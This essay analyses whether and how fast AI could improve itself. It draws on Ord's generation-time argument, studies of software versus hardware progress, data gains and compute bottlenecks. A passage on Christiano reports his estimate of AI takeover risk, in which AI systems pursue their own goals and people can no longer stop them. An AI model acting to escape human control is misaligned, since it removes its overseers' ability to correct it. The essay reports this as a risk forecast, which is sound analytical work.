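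People who follow the field closely disagree about whether the process has started. In February 2026, the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 12* said that the intelligence explosion had begun because AI was meaningfully accelerating its own development. Nine months later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, still wrote that full-strength self-improvement might arrive in 2027. Some of this disagreement arises because people use the same words for different events, as the gradualists would expect.

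### What growth to infinity requires

Ord's analysis makes the gradual view more precise. In the equation economists usually use, AI improves at a rate proportional to its capability, *A*, raised to some power. Any power above 1, even 1.01, makes capability reach infinity in a finite time, so the equation appears to put a sharp boundary at 1 between two very different futures.

Ord shows that the boundary depends on the choice of equation. If the rate is proportional to *A* × log *A* instead, growth eventually overtakes every exponential, but capability is finite at every future date. This could happen if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the number grows, because they learn from one another.

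Such cases are rare if improvement is continuous, meaning that every tiny gain immediately contributes to the next. In practice, developers must design, train and test a system before it can help build its successor. Ord illustrates this delay, called the generation time, with the howl from a microphone placed 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps too short for most listeners to notice. A step in AI development can last months or years.

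Once growth comes in steps, capability can reach infinity only under strict conditions:

1. Each generation adds a finite amount of capability, so any finite number of generations gives a finite total.
2. Capability can therefore become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many generations fit in before that date.
3. They fit only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough to have a finite sum. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, continued in the same way, add up to more than any limit. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year never add up to more than two years.
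4. If the times do shrink fast enough, the gains can be small, provided that capability does not level off.

The table compares two invented cases, both starting from a capability of 2. With fixed generation times, each system takes 12 months to build and has the square of its predecessor's capability. With shrinking generation times, each system takes half as long to build as the one before but adds only one unit of capability.

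| Generation | Fixed times: month completed | Capability | Shrinking times: month completed | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 | 24 | 16 | 18 | 4 |
| 3 | 36 | 256 | 21 | 5 |
| 4 | 48 | 65,536 | 22.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 60 | about 4.3 billion | 23.25 | 7 |

In the case with fixed generation times, capability grows much faster than an exponential but always remains finite. Growth looks unremarkable in the case with shrinking times, yet capability reaches infinity at month 24. No laboratory could reach that point, because the 26th generation would take less than a second, and its capability would be only 28.

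Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to fall anywhere near zero. An AI might redesign the software around a model in seconds, but improving a model's initial training takes months, and developing new chip-making equipment can take decades. The faster loops affect only a small part of what makes a model good at research, so they soon run out of improvements unless the slower loops also advance.

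He considers it plausible that growth will pass through several phases. It would start as an exponential at the pace of human research. As AI took over the work, each generation would take less time and the growth rate would climb. Once that time could fall no further, growth would settle into a faster exponential, then level off as improvements ran out. If every generation doubled capability and the time per generation fell from a year to a month, capability would go from doubling each year to growing about 4,000-fold each year. The growth rate would climb throughout the transition, so the explosion would have no definite starting date.

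This also limits what economists can learn from an elasticity above 1. Suppose capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued, capability would rise about 300-fold in a year but still be finite at every later date, even though the usual equation suggests growth to infinity. Ord argues that nobody can confirm or rule out growth to infinity from measurements over a limited period without strong assumptions about the equation. He treats an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion. He also suggests that governments could require laboratories to report their generation times.

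A government might not need to know whether growth will accelerate towards infinity. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade. That could be dangerous even if the basic shape of the growth curve stayed the same.

### Gradual causes and sudden growth

People who believe in a threshold can accept that AI's contribution rises gradually, because a gradual cause can still have a sudden effect. Suppose each batch of 100 improvements leads to 70 more in the next round, a ratio of 0.7, and the ratio then rises by 0.1 every round. Starting from 100, the rounds bring 70, 56, 50, 50, 55, 67, 86, 121 and 182 improvements. The ratio reaches 1 in the fourth round without any visible jump in improvements, but five rounds later the number per round has more than tripled.

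Amdahl's law gives a similar result. The work people still do limits the speed of research, but the limit rises as their share shrinks. Suppose AI does its share almost instantly and takes over another tenth of the work each year. Going from 10 to 20 per cent automation makes research only about 13 per cent faster, while going from 80 to 90 per cent doubles its speed. Lambert's friction would then seem important for years before disappearing quite quickly.

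Lambert's best answer is that the last tenths of the work will be much harder to automate than the early ones. He expects AI to take over engineering and basic model research, but sees no simple way for it to make discoveries that change the whole approach. If the share of work left to humans falls ever more slowly, research may never get far beyond a fixed multiple of its old speed. The dispute then depends on which tasks AI will take over last and how long each will take, and the history of autocomplete and coding agents provides little evidence on either question.

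The gradualists are right that a forecaster has to name an event before giving a date. Mowshowitz accepts that self-improvement will not begin at one moment, but still finds it useful to speak of a point when it has clearly begun in earnest, with people less and less involved and each advance speeding up the next. He distinguishes this point from the date when AI gains a particular ability, and from the date after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A forecaster can estimate each of these even if none of them is sharply defined.

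Some people who expect AI to have ordinary, gradual effects make an exception for self-improvement. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a leading machine-learning conference, defends the view that AI is a normal technology "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, and gives recursive self-improvement as an example. On that view, how AI has spread so far is not enough to determine what would happen if the self-improvement loop became much stronger.

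### Christiano in 2026

In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says he now sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to 12 months. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He says he has no quantitative model behind these judgements and that any probability is subjective.

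In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that month, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that his most obvious past mistake was expecting slower progress. He had changed his mind further because of how well AI had recently performed on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and because of METR's recent finding about Anthropic. He stressed that the pace appeared to have doubled even after allowing for diminishing returns and compute bottlenecks.

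Christiano's account of the mechanism has changed much less than his predicted dates. He still describes AI gradually automating its own development, which increases both the amount and the quality of research labour. Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016. Christiano's gradualism was always a claim about the order in which systems would arrive, and weaker ones did come first.

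His 2018 prediction about world output looks less likely to hold. At 3 per cent a year, output rises by about 13 per cent in four years. If superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and doubled output within the following year, output would not have doubled over a four-year period first. The prediction could still come true if factories and other physical industries took several years to respond.

Mother Jones reports that dates as early as his are unusual even among people who fear extreme risks from AI, most of whom think in years rather than months. If he is right, the weaker systems will give less warning than his earlier argument seemed to imply. A government would have time to pass a law if a slightly worse version arrived a year before the decisive one, but not if it arrived only a month before.

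## Whether software progress comes in steps

Software usually improves more evenly across a whole field than in a single algorithm, where progress often comes in jumps. In language models, a few large ideas seem to have produced a fairly smooth record, because their benefits kept growing as laboratories bought more computation. People who say that nobody can date the threshold contrast hardware, which improves along a smooth curve, with software, which they say has to wait for somebody to have the right idea.

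### Why a single algorithm can jump

A new algorithm is a set of instructions, so anyone who understands it can start using it at once. The gain isn't spread out over time as it is with a better chip, which requires building factories and replacing old machines.

An algorithm can also change how the number of steps in a task grows with the task's size. A simple way to sort a list is to compare every item with every other, which takes about *n*² steps for *n* items. A better method sorts small parts of the list and merges them, which takes about *n* log₂ *n* steps. The better method is about 100 times as fast for a thousand items. For a million, it is 50,000 times as fast, a gain that would take 31 years of hardware progress at the rate of Moore's law.

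Progress on a single problem can be very uneven. The method taught in schools for multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and columns takes about *n*³ steps, but mathematicians have proved that smaller exponents are enough. According to METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), the lowest proven exponent fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, but six improvements since 2010 have lowered it by only 0.0024. Extending the 1969 to 1990 trend in a straight line would give an exponent of about 1.7 for 2024, which is impossible because just writing down the answer takes *n*² steps.

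### Why a whole field can look smooth

Suppose a field of software becomes about 130 times as efficient in ten years. This could come from 100 improvements of 5 per cent each, which multiply to 131, or from three fivefold improvements, which multiply to 125. If the improvements arrive at random, the standard deviation of the number per year is the square root of the average number per year.

If software progress comes from small improvements, averaging ten a year with a standard deviation of 3.2, the yearly gain on a logarithmic scale varies by about 32 per cent of its mean. If it comes from large improvements, averaging 0.3 a year with a standard deviation of 0.55, the yearly gain varies by about 180 per cent of its mean, and about three years in four would bring no progress.

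The difference matters even more for forecasting the next decade. If small improvements keep coming at the same average rate, there is a 95 per cent chance that the total gain will be between about 50-fold and 350-fold. If progress depends on large improvements, there is a 5 per cent chance that none will arrive and an 8 per cent chance that six or more will, for a total gain of at least 15,000-fold.

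Real hardware progress is less smooth than the hundred small improvements. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the yearly fall in the cost of transistors, on a logarithmic scale, varied by 48 per cent of its mean. Progress in some mature software is not much more uneven. Gurobi, a company that sells planning and scheduling software, tests each new version on the same machine and the same problems. METR reports that Gurobi's four annual releases from 2022 to 2025 brought gains of 13, 8.6, 13.1 and 0.6 per cent, which vary by about two-thirds of their mean. Four releases are too few for a precise comparison, but they don't suggest a sharp contrast with hardware.

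The chess program Stockfish is another case of many small gains. A third party tests every development version on the same machine, in 20,000 games against a fixed opponent. Software changes alone added about 675 Elo points between 2013 and 2026, or around 50 a year.

Averages over many problems can also hide large steps. If a new method speeds up one problem in every 50 by a factor of five and leaves the others unchanged, the geometric average speed rises by only about 3 per cent. A customer comparing annual releases would see nothing unusual, even though the people working on that problem would consider the method a breakthrough.

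### What the older studies measured

Researchers have compared software progress with hardware progress in many fields, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reviews several of these studies. In one, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran 2019 programs for solving logical problems on computers from about 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, so two decades of better software had helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

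Sherry and Thompson (2021) examined more than 100 families of algorithms and found that many had stagnated while others had improved enormously. For problems with a million inputs, 30 to 43 per cent of the families had improved faster than hardware. A forecaster therefore can't infer much about any one family from the typical rate of progress.

Hernandez and Brown (2020) studied image classification by rebuilding well-known open-source models. They found that matching the performance of AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019. Cotra based her underestimate of software progress mainly on this kind of evidence. The result is a good measure of the total improvement over seven years, but weaker evidence about whether that improvement was steady.

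The rate of progress can also change over decades without an obvious jump. Studies reviewed by Ho and colleagues found that linear programming, a planning method, became more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995, or about 2.7-fold a year. From about 2001 to 2020, it became nine times faster, or 12 per cent a year.

Progress has slowed similarly on problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. In a 2013 report on progress in six domains, Katja Grace wrote that some algorithms for these problems had roughly doubled in speed each year. Later solvers became about 50 times as fast between 2001 and 2020, or 23 per cent a year, and Gurobi's recent releases average about 9 per cent. The studies used different programs and test problems, so the rates are not exactly comparable. They still show that extending a smooth trend can produce a badly wrong forecast, even without a sudden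 breakthrough.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly five to 14 months. They analysed 231 models, drawing on results from about 200 papers and their own tests of 25 models. They measured performance by how well the models predicted text from Wikipedia and from a standard collection of English.

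They assumed that progress was smooth, so their result is not evidence that it was. In their equation, better algorithms have the same effect as a larger model and more training text, and this effect grows by a fixed percentage each year. They also tried versions in which the benefit of scale changed over time, and these predicted new data almost as well. A few hundred scattered results are not enough to distinguish a steady stream of small ideas from one or two large ones.

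### What the move to transformers explains

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual ideas behind the trend. They took Ho and colleagues' estimate to mean that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to explain the full gain with those ideas.

The researchers first ran ablations, experiments that replace one improvement at a time with its older equivalent. They trained a small language model with 3.6 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and measured how much more computation each older version needed to reach the same error. Rescaling numbers earlier in each layer gave the largest reduction in computation, a factor of 1.87. A better procedure for adjusting the parameters reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a better way of representing word order by a factor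 of 1.44. Other changes had smaller effects.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates predicted that a modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as the older design used for comparison, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient. The paper compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in the Model T. Replacing one part at a time can therefore make each part look more important than it was.

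Gundlach and colleagues then included published estimates for improvements they had not tested. These were about threefold for better data, 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into pieces, and twofold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. This brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving a gap of roughly 290-fold.

To explain the gap, they tested whether some ideas save more computation at larger scales. They compared the transformer, introduced in 2017, with an older design called a long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM reads text one piece at a time and carries a summary forward. A transformer can process a whole passage in parallel during training, and each piece of text can draw directly on earlier ones. They trained both designs at many sizes, the largest having between 20 and 30 million parameters.

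The avoidable part of the error fell in proportion to *C*^−0.067 for the LSTM and *C*^−0.093 for the transformer, where *C* is the training computation. This small difference in exponents makes the transformer's advantage grow without limit as computation increases. To match the transformer, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation at one level of error and 29 times as much at a lower one. A transformer without most of the later improvements had an exponent of −0.089, so those improvements gave nearly the same saving at every scale tested.

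They extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the training compute that the general trend among notable models implies for 2023. The table shows how much each source of progress contributes at that scale.

| Source of progress | Gain in efficiency by 2023 |
|---|---|
| Move from LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements with the same effect at every scale | 2.6-fold |
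| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The new total is within a factor of 6.5 of the original estimate. The first two rows account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale, and both gains grow with computation. Better data, which the table leaves out, could explain part of the remaining gap.

The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so the total is very uncertain. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the small-scale results held fixed. But the two ideas that depend on scale still accounted for most of the gain, so the finding that progress was concentrated in a few ideas is more reliable than the 3,360-fold total.

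The estimate might even understate the importance of scale. Gundlach and colleagues treated the savings from mixture-of-experts models as a constant factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which those savings grow with computation, reaching sevenfold and 20-fold at large scales.

### Steps in ideas, smoothness in results

One large idea can produce many years of steady progress. The computation used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with each increase. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, transformers of unchanged design would become about 63 per cent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, just because laboratories trained them with more computation. Forethought points out that an analyst could easily mistake the growing value of one idea for a steady flow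 of new ones.

The measured rate therefore depends on the baseline. The models in that example are mixture-of-experts transformers that are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers does not grow. Both measurements are correct, but only a comparison with recent models shows whether researchers are still finding better methods.

There was still a jump in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the training budget the same trend implies for that year. At Ho and colleagues' average rate of progress, a gain of that size would take about four years. A laboratory that switched to the transformer in 2017 would have had the gain immediately, and the gain would have increased as its budget grew. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress is "more punctuated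 than smooth exponential trends would suggest".

This supports the sceptics' view that ideas come in steps and the forecasters' view that results improve smoothly. While budgets keep growing, a forecaster can predict part of the future gain from methods that laboratories already have. Software progress is then smooth partly because hardware growth is smooth, so the two trends are not independent.

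The next idea as important as the transformer is much harder to predict. Only one such idea appeared in the 11 years from 2012 to 2023. If these ideas arrive at random, the usual 95 per cent interval for their average frequency runs from one every two years to one every four centuries. This record therefore provides almost no basis for a forecast that needs another such idea, and a better basis for one that needs only more scale and many small improvements.

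### How much comes from better data

Better data may account for much of the software progress that design changes don't explain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho, compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. If software became ten times as efficient each year, the later model's methods should be about a million times as efficient, but Ho does not think the two designs differ enough to explain a gain that large.

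Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), attributes most of the improvement to training text. He notes that Llama 2, an earlier open model, was trained mostly on random web pages with little filtering, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions designed to raise its test scores. Qwen3 can therefore score higher on a benchmark without a comparable improvement in the underlying algorithm.

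Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, used small models to compare the gains from better training data and better model designs. They chose a public design and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained a model on every combination, and compared how much computation each needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computation 12-fold over the period, while better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold, less than the 44-fold reduction that would result if the separate gains multiplied.

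Progress was uneven from year to year. Models trained on the Pile, which added scientific papers, computer code and legal texts, did much worse on these tests than models trained on the 2019 collection of web pages. Patel and Han think this is because little in the new sources helped with the kind of questions they asked. Tests of legal or scientific knowledge might have shown progress that year.

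The two experiments measured different things, so these results do not necessarily contradict the finding that most progress came from the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues trained their models on the same text, so they could not measure gains from better data. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so they could not measure the gain from moving from LSTMs to transformers. They also used at most 10¹⁹ operations, too few to show the full benefit of designs that help at larger scale.

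If data drives most current progress, future gains may resemble the hundred small improvements more than the three large ones. A team can test many filters and mixtures of text without waiting for a conceptual breakthrough. But most of the collections Patel and Han used were selected from the same scrape of the web, and a laboratory can filter a fixed supply only a limited number of times. A smooth trend based on better filtering could therefore slow unless gains start to come from new or artificial data.

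### Why estimates of the yearly rate differ

Epoch AI lists estimates of software progress whose error ranges run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The table includes the main estimates, such as Scher's from 2025, along with Ho's own best guess. "Initial training" means the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
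| Patel and Han | Initial training of small models | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Initial training as budgets grow | 2.1-fold | No yearly range |
| Ho and colleagues | Initial training | about 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Scher | Mostly initial training | about 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI | All stages of training | about 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The ranges mean different things. Patel and Han's covers only the noise in their experiment. Scher's range and Ho's range of 2 to 50 are personal judgements, each with a stated 80 per cent chance of containing the true rate. The range for Ho and colleagues comes from a later analysis with newer data and is wider than the one they first published.

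The disagreement is partly about scope, because an estimate for initial training omits gains from later stages, such as teaching a model to reason at length before it answers. Companies publish little about how much computation those stages use, so analysts can't reliably measure their efficiency.

Some of the other apparent jumps in software progress come from sparse data. A simple way to measure progress is to compare how much training computation different models needed to reach the same level of ability. With few models, one unusual pair can largely determine the estimate. GPT-5 appeared about a month after the similarly capable Grok 4 and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolating from that pair alone gives progress of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, a year.

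More elaborate methods use more models but need stronger assumptions. Ho and colleagues assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. If the laboratories with the largest budgets also have the best software, it is hard to tell how much of their success comes from each. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times slower. A single 2025 analysis by Ho and others gave estimates of sixfold, tenfold or 20-fold a year, depending on the method.

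Deciding whose computation to count is also difficult. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of the training computation. Analysts usually count only the small model's computation, which makes software appear more than 30 times as efficient, although somebody had to train the large model first. This is progress for a company copying an existing ability, but it does not show that the first company to reach a new ability could do so with as little computation.

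Developers can add to the error by tuning their models to benchmarks. Ho thinks this exaggerates progress only slightly, because models also improve on other tasks, but he has no precise figure.

He still considers a rate of several-fold a year likely, because different methods agree on that much. His 80 per cent range runs from twofold to 50-fold a year. The hundredfold gain imagined earlier for full automation would take more than six and a half years at the low end and about 14 months at the high end. Those estimates assume steady progress, so the possibility of large steps makes the true range wider.

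### Whether progress has recently jumped

A large enough step can show up even in an average over many tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. A separate estimate found that the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training computation. Progress at threefold a year would take about two years to produce a gain of that size.

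This is evidence against the idea that averaging always hides breakthroughs. Forecasters who extended the older trend would have predicted slower progress than occurred. But the change was a faster rate that they could detect and include in later forecasts, not a sudden jump to full automation.

In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR collected public records of software vulnerabilities, mathematical results and improved algorithms to check whether the rate of discovery had shown a similar change around January 2026.

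The clearest change was in the number of software vulnerabilities disclosed. Developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, disclosed six in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. For Firefox, the figure rose from 210 to 342. Some of the increase may reflect heavy spending on the search, and AI systems received explicit credit for only 11 per cent of the Firefox discoveries. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting rose much more slowly, although those records can lag by months or years.

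Mathematics probably accelerated too, but METR found the effect harder to measure. Monthly submissions in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July, which may mean more discoveries or just more papers. In 2026, AI also helped solve three problems from well-known lists. Solutions to such problems are rare enough that three in a year is only weak evidence of a new trend.

The seven records of algorithmic improvement are the most relevant to self-improvement, and none showed a clear acceleration. They included Stockfish, Gurobi, matrix multiplication and data compression, along with two contests to train a small AI model as quickly as possible. In the contest for image classifiers, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23 per cent, an improvement that was not unusually large by historical standards. In the contest for language models, there was little progress from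 January to August 2025, but regular improvement from September. AI received credit for five contributions, but METR could not tell whether unreported use of AI had helped with others.

Cunningham and Rush were surprised because another team had reported in January that AI improved the best known results on all five optimisation problems it tried. One possible explanation is that companies keep their best discoveries secret. METR later concluded that development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which fits this explanation but does not show whether the gain came from a few large improvements or many small ones. AI agents collected and analysed the August data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

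### What data would decide the matter

A laboratory could answer much of the question, without revealing how its software changes work, by publishing a dated list of those it adopted and how much compute each one saved at several scales of training. If five changes out of several hundred accounted for most of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, future progress would depend heavily on rare ideas. If most of the gain came from hundreds of small savings, a forecaster could treat software much more like hardware.

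Outsiders also need better information about computation. Cunningham and colleagues note that estimates of training computation are uncertain for models released since 2024, and that companies publish little about later stages of training. They ask for efficiency measurements at several scales, which would help separate the effect of new ideas from the growing value of old ones. These measurements should also count gains from better data, which a comparison of designs alone would miss.

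Independent researchers could also test the central extrapolation by training an LSTM with 10²⁰ operations, roughly a thousand times more than Gundlach and colleagues used in their largest LSTM run. If their fitted curves hold at that scale, the LSTM should do no better than a transformer trained with about a hundredth as many operations. A much smaller advantage for the transformer would weaken the case that one idea produced most of the trend.

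## Whether software can advance without more hardware

Even smooth software progress may depend on a growing supply of chips. Researchers often cannot tell whether an idea works until they have trained a model with it, which takes a lot of computation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on final training runs, and the other 90 per cent on experiments and other training that never directly became part of a released product.

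One of the strongest objections to an explosion driven by software alone is the compute bottleneck. If each new idea takes more experiments than the last, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would find improvements more and more slowly, however many AI researchers it ran. AI labour could not sustain an acceleration by itself, and software would keep up its pace only if the laboratory kept adding hardware. AI progress would then be easier to forecast, because the pace of software would depend on the pace of hardware.

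Estimates of the return to research mostly do not account for this problem. Tadepalli says his model does not describe the conditions under which a shortage of compute for experiments or training would prevent an explosion. Eth and Davidson lowered their range to allow for fixed hardware, but they chose the size of the reduction by judgement.

### How far labour can replace chips

The strength of the bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a laboratory can substitute research labour and compute for each other. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute and the laboratory responds by using 0.5 per cent more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 0.5. A fixed amount of hardware puts a ceiling on research effort if the elasticity is below 1, but not if it is 1 or more.

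Suppose labour and hardware have equal weight and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Research then behaves like a 100-day project with 50 days of thinking and programming followed by 50 days of waiting for experiments. A hundredfold rise in labour cuts the first part to half a day, so the project takes 50.5 days and is 1.98 times as fast. Unlimited labour would save only the remaining half-day, so the project could never be more than twice as fast.

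With an elasticity of 2, researchers can replace many experiments with careful thought, and the same hundredfold rise in labour increases research effort about 30 times. In general, if hardware stays at its present level and labour is *L* times its present level, research effort is

(½ + ½ × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity.

For an elasticity of 2, ρ is ½ and the formula gives (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or 30.25. An elasticity of 1 needs a separate formula, which with equal weights is the square root of *L*.

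| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.714 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.833 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.909 | 7.7 | 109 | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 30 | about 250,000 | None |

An elasticity slightly below 1 makes little difference at first but a great deal later.

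Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to a laboratory whose AI can replace all its human researchers. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition for acceleration no longer depends on hardware and becomes φ + λ > 1. If it is below 1, research effort eventually stops growing, and acceleration requires φ > 1. Past improvements would then have to make new ones so much easier to find that progress would accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

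The threshold is also hard to reach in the intermediate case, where the elasticity is exactly 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates from spending that compute has about two-thirds of the weight in AI research, which leaves one-third for labour. If the number of chips is fixed, only the labour share can grow, so the effective return to research is a third of its measured value. The central estimate for language models would fall from 1.89 to 0.63, well below the threshold.

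### Borrowing the answer from factories

Some sceptics have used estimates of the elasticity from other industries. An Epoch AI article used an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing and argued that a software-driven acceleration would die out before efficiency improved tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that, at equal weights, this elasticity would limit software progress to about six times its present speed. Published estimates across the economy imply limits of between about two and 100 times the present speed.

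Forethought doubts that these figures apply to AI research. The ratio of labour to capital in such studies often varies only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would multiply AI labour by many powers of ten. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee. Longer-run estimates also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whatever has become plentiful.

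These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they don't show what the right figure is. Forethought thinks the elasticity for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1, largely because an unlimited supply of researchers could optimise so much that it finds a lower ceiling on progress implausible. In that range, a hundredfold rise in labour increases research effort six to ten times, so the bottleneck would hardly affect the early stages of an explosion. Forethought tentatively gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

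### What laboratories' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity inside AI laboratories. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the price of renting chips and the computation used for research. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so they could check how strongly the laboratories shifted towards it.

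In the first calculation, each 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computation went with a 2.58 per cent rise in computation per employee. An elasticity of 2.58 would mean that compute and labour can easily replace each other, which would make a software-only acceleration possible.

Their second calculation replaces raw computation with the number of experiments a laboratory can run near the scale of its largest models. If the price of computation halves while the largest training run grows tenfold, an experiment at 1 per cent of that run's size costs five times as much. By this measure, experiments have become more expensive relative to wages, yet laboratories have spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests that they could not substitute staff for experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is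 statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, and both calculations have serious weaknesses. Allowing for the size of training runs changed the first result, which should not have happened if raw computation were the right measure. The first result is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, and calculating compute prices another way lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold in their own model. The practical difference could take a long time to appear, since at equal weights the ceiling would be more than 300 times the present effort.

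The second calculation has a worse data problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, and they warn that their estimate could be badly wrong as a result. It also seems inconsistent with the estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs, although the two sources may define training differently.

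Other data are also rough. The staff numbers include people in sales and operations, and some of the wage figures come from job advertisements. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Testing it directly

Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of such data will achieve little and that the field needs experiments. A company could randomly assign different compute budgets to its researchers and compare how much software progress they make. It could also test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, which would show how far small experiments can replace large ones. Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much software progress comes from better data, because a large share would make them less confident in an intelligence explosion.

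The differences in budget would have to be large. If labour and hardware have equal weights, doubling labour while hardware stays fixed raises research effort 1.33 times at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.46 times at an elasticity of 2. Ordinary variation between teams could easily hide that difference. Increasing labour tenfold raises research effort 1.8 and 4.3 times respectively, a much easier difference to detect. A short trial could still underestimate the elasticity, since teams need time to change how they work. Ho and Whitfill add that only a company able to afford a frontier training run can test whether a method works at that scale.

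Researchers have since done parts of this work. Patel and Han's comparison of data and model designs is one controlled test of what drives software progress, though only with small models. But in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues were still asking laboratories to experiment with randomised amounts of labour and compute. They suggested AI agents as a cheaper substitute for human staff. An even cheaper option is for a company to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, but their answers would probably be too imprecise to determine the elasticity.

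*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports a small test in which OpenAI's Codex agent repeated eight research tasks on much more powerful chips, three times each. The average score from an automated reviewer went from 4.51 to 4.26, so the better chips brought no consistent improvement. The paper concludes that the agent's ability to design experiments was the limiting factor. That may be true of agents in early 2026, but a more skilled agent could make better use of the chips and then run short of them.

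### Growth spurts

If AI helps most where results are easy to check, as Cunningham and colleagues expect, it will first speed up the work that needs the least hardware. A programmer can check whether new code is faster by running it, but testing a new model design may take a long training run.

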